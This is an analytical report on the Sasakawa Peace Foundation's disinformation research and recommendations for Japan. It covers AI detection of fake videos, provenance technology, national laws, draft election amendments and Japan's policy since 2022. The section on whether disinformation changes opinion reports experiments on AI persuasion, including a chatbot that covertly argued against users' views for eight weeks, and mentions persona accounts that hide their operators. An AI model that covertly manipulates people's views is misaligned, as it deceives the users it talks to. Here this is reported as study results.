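The last column looks wrong. It has ChatGPT recognising 7.5 per cent of the videos with a visible watermark, the same share as without one (a failure rate of 92.5 per cent), while Gemini recognised every watermarked video. The 30 and 7.5 per cent are probably failure rates that the summary reported as success rates, in which case Grok recognised 70 per cent of the watermarked videos and ChatGPT 92.5 per cent. This does not affect the finding about videos without a watermark, which is more important because anyone who wants to deceive will remove the watermark.

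Sakana AI, a Japanese company that counts defence and intelligence among its main areas of business, presented its specialised software at the January 2026 webinar. The software had analysed posts about Japan and China after Takaichi's November 2025 remarks on a possible crisis over Taiwan. Some posts claimed that public safety in Japan was getting worse, or that crimes against Chinese people were frequent. The software could not class them as fakes, because they appeared as statements by the Chinese government. It compared them with announcements by Japanese authorities, found a mismatch and, after weighing other factors, rated them as probable disinformation. A tool that uses official Japanese statements as its standard will tend to flag disagreement with the Japanese government, including disagreement that later proves justified.

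The same analysis found that criticism of Japan's foreign and security policy surged only after 13 November, when a Chinese vice foreign minister summoned Japan's ambassador and demanded a retraction, rather than straight after Takaichi's remarks. Sakana AI (2026) and the Yomiuri Shimbun later analysed 1.1 million posts and hypothesised, among other things, that China had worked out a unified line before it started criticising Japan on a large scale. The timing is consistent with this, but also with ordinary users reacting to news of the summons.

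At the webinar, Tomoko Nagasako gave the example of a satirical cartoon about Japanese militarism. Such a cartoon can push a narrative without containing any false statements, so no test for falsehood would detect it.

At the March 2025 forum, Tatsuya Kurosaka of Keio University presented Originator Profile, a technique for proving where online content comes from without judging the content itself. He is secretary-general of the association that develops it. A publisher attaches information about itself to whatever it puts online, and an independent body certifies that the information is genuine. Readers can then see who published an article and check that nobody has altered it. Kurosaka also hoped the technique would reduce advertising fraud, which he said cost 2 trillion yen a year worldwide. A Yomiuri survey found demand for this kind of verification, with nine in ten people saying that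 online content should come with proof of its source.

Originator Profile should work well against impersonation. In March 2026, a site imitating Euronews claimed that Péter Magyar, the Hungarian opposition leader, had insulted Trump at a rally. If Euronews used the technique, the fake site could not carry Euronews's certificate, and a reader who looked for it would notice it was missing.

Proving where content came from does not prove that it is true, however. The Ryukyu Shimpo's 2019 story about American missiles in Okinawa, which came from a Russian official, would have carried a valid certificate, while a genuine video from an anonymous witness would have none. The technique therefore helps most with content attributed to a known organisation, and least with the anonymous posts and videos that SPF's newsletters mostly cover.

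### Whether it changes opinion

Osawa's third claim, that the influence of disinformation is growing, is the most disputed. Kazuki Ichida of the Institute for New Operational Domains Studies challenged it in a September 2025 talk, which its host summarised in the Nakasone Peace Institute's *Cognitive Warfare* (2026). Ichida argued that investigators have confirmed that foreign interference happens, but nobody has shown that it works. He said that most research describes particular attacks and pays little attention to their targets and effects, and that media, politicians and experts then overestimate the danger. He did not think false information was the root cause, and expected many of the same problems to remain if it disappeared.

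Ichida also warned of "perception hacking", in which an attacker gains from public alarm about disinformation. If people keep hearing that fakes threaten society, they may start to distrust everything, including accurate news and the electoral system. On this view, a warning like the one SPF gave before the February election could itself add to that distrust.

Some of his argument goes further than his evidence. He noted that the United States had spent the most on countermeasures while its situation got worse, but it might have got even worse without them. The summary of his talk cites no measurement of perception hacking, so on that evidence it is as unproven as the attacks he was sceptical about. His central point is still sound, and it applies to SPF's own material, where plays, accounts and posts measure only activity.

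Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Foreign Studies took a similar position on the panel that Osawa moderated in January 2026. He did not think that large amounts of disinformation necessarily change behaviour, and found it hard to call state cognitive warfare a success so far. He was more worried about a future in which people need AI to tell whether something is true.

Experiments show more clearly that AI can persuade people who engage with it. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

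AI persuasion seems to lose most of its effect when it is concealed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

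These results support Ichida's view of the kind of operation SPF mostly records. Someone who sees a fake Iranian missile strike while scrolling gives it far less time than the participants gave their chatbot. A one-point shift could decide a very close election, but only if the operation reached almost the whole electorate. The results are less reassuring about personas like GoLaxy's. An account that hides who runs it but argues its case openly and at length to one person at a time falls somewhere between the two conditions Velez and his colleagues compared, and it could be much more effective than a video with millions of plays.

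A single image can still affect what people believe in the moment. Guo and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Suzuki summarised, found that people believed headlines more when a realistic AI image seemed to provide strong evidence for them. Participants with better digital literacy were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and those inclined towards conspiracy theories were worse. Believing a headline is a much smaller step than changing a vote, so this result is compatible with the weak effect of covert persuasion.

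The usual remedy for such images is a label. The University of Tokyo's *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026) reports a test of labels on videos with 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India. The researchers compared a strong warning with the discreet "made with AI" type of label that is now standard. They asked participants to rate each video's accuracy on a seven-point scale and also measured how unsure they were. The discreet label did little to make people more wary, and the researchers concluded that it may not be enough to stop them accepting false information. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it does not show how much better a stronger warning would do.

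The same team collected 3.36 million posts on X from October and November 2025 that contained keywords related to false information. Criticism of political parties and the media was the most common topic, and many posts attacked a source's credibility. The researchers feared that people who take in enough of these posts will also reject accurate information. They recommended testing measures that help users tell true from false, rather than only make them more suspicious.

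## The comparison of national laws and the recommendations for Japan

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation based its 2022 recommendations on a comparison of Japan with seven other jurisdictions, using the law as it stood in November 2021. Its staff answered seven questions about each jurisdiction with "yes", "no" or "partly". "Partly" also covers measures a government was only considering.

### Eight jurisdictions, seven questions

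| | US | UK | Germany | France | Singapore | EU | Taiwan | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body that monitors disinformation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law to investigate and punish election interference | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Elections as critical infrastructure | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Cyber counterattack against interference | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
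| Law regulating platforms | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Media literacy teaching | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fact-checkers (government + independent) | Yes (1+61) | Yes (0+7) | Yes (1+6) | Yes (0+17) | Yes (1+2) | Yes (1+1) | Yes (1+4) | Yes (0+3) |

The scoring was stricter for Japan than for the other countries. Taiwan got a "partly" for platform regulation after a minister said the government was considering fines. Japan got a "no", although a communications ministry panel had said it would consider a code of conduct if voluntary measures failed. Germany has a "partly" for counterattack in this table but a "no" in SPF's chapter on Germany.

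Only the United States had a full "yes" on critical infrastructure and on counterattack. The Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, which allowed it to help any election office that asked. In November 2018, US Cyber Command cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access for several days, starting on the day of the midterm elections. Two of SPF's five recommendations are therefore based largely on US practice.

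None of the seven questions concerns whether a measure worked. The United States had most of these defences by 2020, yet SPF called the exploitation of QAnon around that year's election a clear example of how effective Russian disinformation can be.

Some of the answers are also out of date. Britain has since passed the National Security Act 2023. *Foreign Influence in Japan*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends the act as a model for Japan.

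### Three ways to regulate

SPF sorted the laws into three models. In the European model, governments mainly regulate platforms. Germany's law covers social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, they have 24 hours or seven days, depending on how clear the case is, to remove content that is illegal under the criminal code. If they don't, they risk a fine of up to 50 million euros. By 2020 the authorities had imposed one fine, of two million euros, on Facebook for an incomplete report. Critics feared that companies would err on the side of deleting too much. The law also does little about false stories that don't violate the criminal code.

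The United States and Taiwan punish foreign interference after it happens. Under a 2018 US executive order, the director of national intelligence has 45 days after an election to report on foreign interference. The attorney general and the homeland security secretary then have 45 days to decide on sanctions, which can freeze assets and bar Americans from doing business with the people responsible.

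Singapore and Malaysia regulate falsehoods in general, whoever spreads them. In Singapore, the government decides what is false and can order a correction. SPF found that most published cases concerned criticism of government policy by domestic groups and media. In July 2020, the month of a general election, the government ordered an opposition party to correct its claims about spending on foreign students.

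### Taiwan's law and its 20-minute rule

Taiwan's Anti-Infiltration Act, which took effect in January 2020, bans certain acts done on the instructions, or with the money, of a hostile foreign force. These include making political donations, campaigning, spreading disinformation and disrupting lawful demonstrations. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The Act does not apply to a Taiwanese voter who repeats a Chinese claim out of conviction, so prosecutors have to prove a foreign link. Puma Shen could not prove that China paid the YouTubers he studied, and without such proof prosecutors cannot use the Act against them.

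Taiwan relies on its "2-2-2" rule to respond quickly to false stories. A government team that finds one has to publish a rebuttal within 20 minutes, in at most 200 characters and with two pictures. Every ministry had such a "meme engineering" team by the end of 2019, under the digital minister Audrey Tang. The teams use mascots and comic images so that corrections spread as well as rumours do.

Twenty minutes is enough to restate a known fact but rarely enough to find out who started a story. A fast correction can also backfire. Kengo Ushiwaka (2026), in *認知戦における「修正ナラティブ」と政府信頼性*, a commentary published by the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, cites a study of Japan's toilet paper shortage early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The study found that corrections may have done more than the original rumour to alert people to the shortage and encourage them to buy.

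Ushiwaka nevertheless regards Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election as a success. Clips suggesting fraud in the count spread from both Chinese and Taiwanese sources, but the result stood. Private fact-checkers did most of the checking, and the government publicised their findings. Before the vote, journalists, fact-checkers and election officials also warned people to expect claims of a rigged count, a technique called prebunking. Taiwan used these measures together, and nobody can tell from one election which of them helped or whether the public would have accepted the result anyway.

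### The five recommendations

SPF's questions follow the order of its recommendations, so almost every "no" for Japan became a proposal:

1. The government should set up a centre to monitor and analyse foreign disinformation and, with the judicial authorities, respond to it. It should also consider a law allowing sanctions after an attack and any countermeasures that international law permits.
2. Elections should become critical infrastructure, including voting and counting systems and the channels that election boards use to inform the public. Boards would have to report incidents and would share warnings through a joint body. Political parties and the systems behind opinion polls would get help with security.
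3. Japan should use active cyber defence (ACD) against information operations, starting with attribution, and give the state legal authority to do so in peacetime. SPF left the details of who would do what for later research.
4. The government and the platforms should write a code of conduct together. It would cover the removal of false information and bot accounts, the transparency of algorithms and political advertising, and links to the original article when a platform republishes news.
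5. Schools should teach critical thinking, logical fallacies and the methods of cognitive attack as part of the national curriculum. The government should run a website that collects fact-checks by private organisations, without judging the content itself, and publish a white paper on disinformation.

The fourth proposal is a loose form of co-regulation. In co-regulation, the law normally sets the principles and companies work out the details. SPF thought the principles for regulating disinformation were still unclear, so it wanted the state and platforms to settle those together too.

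### The draft laws

SPF also drafted amendments to three laws. In the election law, a new Article 137-4 would ban campaigning by anyone who colludes with a foreign government to harm the fairness of a Japanese election. The existing offence of publishing falsehoods about candidates would explicitly cover audio and video. Publishing false or distorted claims about elections in order to destroy trust in them would become an offence under Article 235(3), with a maximum penalty of four years in prison or a fine of one million yen. A parallel article in the referendum law would punish falsehoods about a proposed constitutional amendment.

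Under a new Article 142-8, election boards would certify private groups to investigate harmful online content. An amended provider-liability law would let these groups ask platforms to take down posts that defame a candidate. If the poster did not object within two days, the platform could remove the post without having to pay damages.

Article 4-2 of the same draft would go further by letting the boards and certified groups request the name and address of the person behind a post when foreign interference threatened the fairness of an election. This condition is circular, because investigators often need the name to find out whether the interference is foreign. The article does not require a court order, and it would give fact-checkers an investigative power that is hard to reconcile with their role as independent observers.

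### Free speech for whom?

SPF limits its proposals to foreign interference, arguing that Article 21 protects only the free speech of Japanese nationals. It cites a Supreme Court ruling that the constitution does not protect some political activity by foreigners.

The draft Article 235(3) and the draft offences concerning candidates and referendums apply to "anyone", not only to foreigners. According to SPF's account of Germany's 2021 election, the far-right AfD, a domestic party with seats in parliament, spread some of the false claims about postal voting that the election authority had to correct. A Japanese party that did the same could face prosecution under the draft laws if it meant to undermine trust in the vote. There may be a good case for such a law, but it cannot rest on an argument about the rights of foreigners.

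The offence would probably be enforced mainly against people in Japan, because the Japanese police cannot reach people overseas. SPF concedes in a note that Japanese criminal law has little effect on disinformation from abroad, although the Supreme Court has upheld a conviction for obscene material sent from outside the country.

The Supreme Court case is *McLean*, in which the justice minister had refused an American's application to extend his stay, partly because of his political activities. The court ruled on 4 October 1978, a year earlier than the date SPF gives. According to the passage SPF quotes, foreigners have political freedom, except for activities that influence Japan's political decisions or their implementation. This exception is narrower than SPF's opening claim that Article 21 protects only nationals.

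SPF also admits that the case decided how much discretion the minister had over residence and did not settle whether foreigners' political activity is lawful. SPF still suggests that Japan could one day restrict all campaigning by foreigners during elections. That would stop even a permanent resident with no ties to any government from campaigning, and *McLean* provides little support for it. Under official guidance on the election law, foreigners may campaign.

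Article 137-4 is the easiest of the drafts to defend. It requires collusion with a foreign government and an intent to harm the election, so it would apply equally to Japanese and foreign agents and would not restrict ordinary opinion.

### What Japan has done since 2022

Japan's National Security Strategy of December 2022 was the first to highlight information warfare in the cognitive domain as a growing challenge, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *Japan-Europe cooperation against foreign information manipulation and interference*. The Strategist's *To combat disinformation, Japan could draw lessons from Australia and Europe* reports that the government set up a unit in the Cabinet Secretariat in April 2023 to collect and analyse foreign disinformation. The unit is the closest equivalent to the centre that SPF had proposed 14 months earlier.

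Other ministries built up their own capacity. *The responses to information manipulation, including spread of disinformation*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a December 2023 cooperation agreement with the United States and rebuttals of false claims about treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. The defence ministry created an information warfare team in fiscal 2024. With so many offices involved, RUSI recommended that Japan choose a single lead department.

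The National Intelligence Council law, which parliament passed on 27 May 2026, may provide one. It creates a council under the prime minister and a National Intelligence Bureau that brings together information from the police and the foreign and defence ministries, among others. Yeung and Asada (2026), in *Japan is launching its first centralized intelligence agency since WWII. Here’s why*, described the new body as controversial. One reason, according to ThreatCluster's digest of press reports, *Japan Establishes National Intelligence Council Amid Civil Liberties Concerns* (2026), is that the law does not provide for parliamentary oversight of intelligence work. SPF had wanted the state to publish information about its enforcement against disinformation, but a general intelligence agency is likely to be more secretive.

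The legal half of the first recommendation is unfinished. On 26 October 2026, experts on a government panel said Japan had no law against covert attempts to shape public opinion for a foreign government, according to News On Japan's *Japan Plans New Laws to Strengthen Intelligence Capabilities*. The government now plans a register of foreign agents, which would cover people at consultancies, think tanks and advertising agencies who act for a foreign government by contacting officials, offering money or spreading information that may affect elections. Jiji Press' *Japan Mulling Registration System for Foreign Agents* (2026) reports that a bill is expected as early as spring 2027, with penalties for failing to register. A register targets concealment rather than falsehood, so it fits SPF's focus on foreign interference better than SPF's own Article 235(3) does. Like Taiwan's Act, it will depend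 on proving the foreign link.

The second recommendation, on election infrastructure, seems to have had no follow-up.

On the third, parliament passed ACD legislation in May 2025. It lets the government analyse communications data for signs of attacks on important computer systems, and lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces disable an attacker's servers. The legislation does not adopt SPF's idea that a rumour can be a kind of cyberattack. It appears not to cover most disinformation, because posting a false story from an ordinary account does not involve attacking a computer. It could help when an influence operation begins with hacking, as in 2016, when the US Democrats' emails were stolen.

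Japan also keeps attribution, the first step in SPF's version of ACD, mostly private. Elcano's paper finds that Japan prefers to handle cases through diplomacy rather than publicly name the state responsible. The Ministry of Defense's *Integrated Information Warfare with Special Regard to the Cognitive Dimension* also rules out responding in kind, pledging that Japan will never manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation.

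Platform regulation has changed the most. A revised provider-liability law, now called the Information Distribution Platform Act, took effect in April 2025. It requires large platforms to deal promptly with complaints from people whose rights a post has infringed, such as by defaming them. SPF had asked for a similar duty, but the complaint procedure does not cover a false story that harms no particular person. Removing posts also has limits because a coordinated foreign campaign can replace them almost instantly, as The Strategist notes.

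In July 2026 parliament amended both this law and the election law. *選挙SNS法案13日成立へ 24年兵庫県知事選など発端に議論 偽情報規制、AI表示義務化 参院政治改革特別委* (竜門, 2026) reports that the bill places duties on both platforms and users who post, and requires labels on AI content. It is due to take effect on 1 March 2027, in time for that spring's local elections. The debate began with a domestic controversy, the 2024 election for governor of Hyogo, and Japan's biggest legal change on election falsehoods therefore covers the domestic speech that SPF had said it would leave out.

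The amendment resembles co-regulation. The law requires platforms to reduce the harm that false information does to elections, and the communications ministry recommends how. The ministry's draft guideline of 23 October 2026 includes cutting off advertising income and putting warnings on AI images (春夏冬, 2026, *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案 収益化停止やAI画像の警告表示 総務省が意見募集*). Platforms that ignore the recommendations face no penalty. J-CAST News (2026) doubted that a law without penalties would achieve much, and interviewed Kazunori Kawamura of Takushoku University, who wanted election boards, police and platforms to work together. Fines might make companies more diligent, but Germany's experience suggests that fines could also lead companies to delete lawful posts.

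The amendment also allows ordinary voters to campaign by email from March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *一般の有権者もメールで選挙運動が可能に 改正公選法、2027年3月1日施行* (2026). They could already campaign by direct message on social media, an inconsistency that SPF had criticised.

Progress on the fifth recommendation is harder to see. Ushiwaka finds Japan's media literacy teaching unsystematic, especially for middle-aged and older people, and thinks the country relies too much on checking facts after a falsehood has spread. People tend to believe what they have heard repeatedly, so a later correction may not change their minds. They also have to trust whoever issues the correction, and in a 2023 OECD survey only 33.6 per cent of Japanese respondents trusted their national government. Ushiwaka recommends prebunking, a clear account of what is happening, and regular cooperation with independent fact-checkers.

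This criticism applies to part of SPF's plan, since a fact-checking website helps only after a false story appears. SPF's school curriculum, which would teach pupils the methods of manipulation in advance, is close to prebunking.

### How much was SPF's doing?

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF) says that Japan's national security strategy took up its proposals on information warfare and active cyber defense (ACD). This is possible, since SPF published its report on 7 February 2022, ten months before the strategy, and Jun Osawa had worked in the secretariat that handles national security policy. However, SPF does not identify a passage in the strategy that came from its work or an official who used it.

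Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began 17 days after the report came out, may also explain why Japan wrote information warfare into its strategy. Kuwahara (2026), in *Japan’s policy responses to foreign disinformation campaigns*, names the invasion among the events that greatly raised concern about disinformation around the world. Japan might well have made the change without any think tank's advice. The February report gave little detail on ACD, so any influence SPF had on that subject more likely came through its other work.

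SPF's complaint about slow implementation is fair for the law on foreign interference, which is still only a plan. It is less fair for active cyber defense (ACD), because Japan passed legislation about two and a half years after the strategy.

SPF has stayed in contact with institutions that do the kind of work it recommends. Fabiani's *Dialogue Held with Swedish Delegation on Influence Operations* (2024) describes a discussion SPF hosted on 15 November 2024 with Magnus Hjort, head of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, about how influence operations in Europe differ from those in the Asia-Pacific. SPF's *Event report* (2025) covers a symposium on 11 July 2025 with the Japan Fact-Check Center and DSET, a Taiwanese institute for research on democracy and technology. Speakers compared examples of cooperation between government, companies and citizens, and discussed the use of AI in both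 spreading and countering disinformation. Neither meeting produced a published agreement or a new proposal to the Japanese government.
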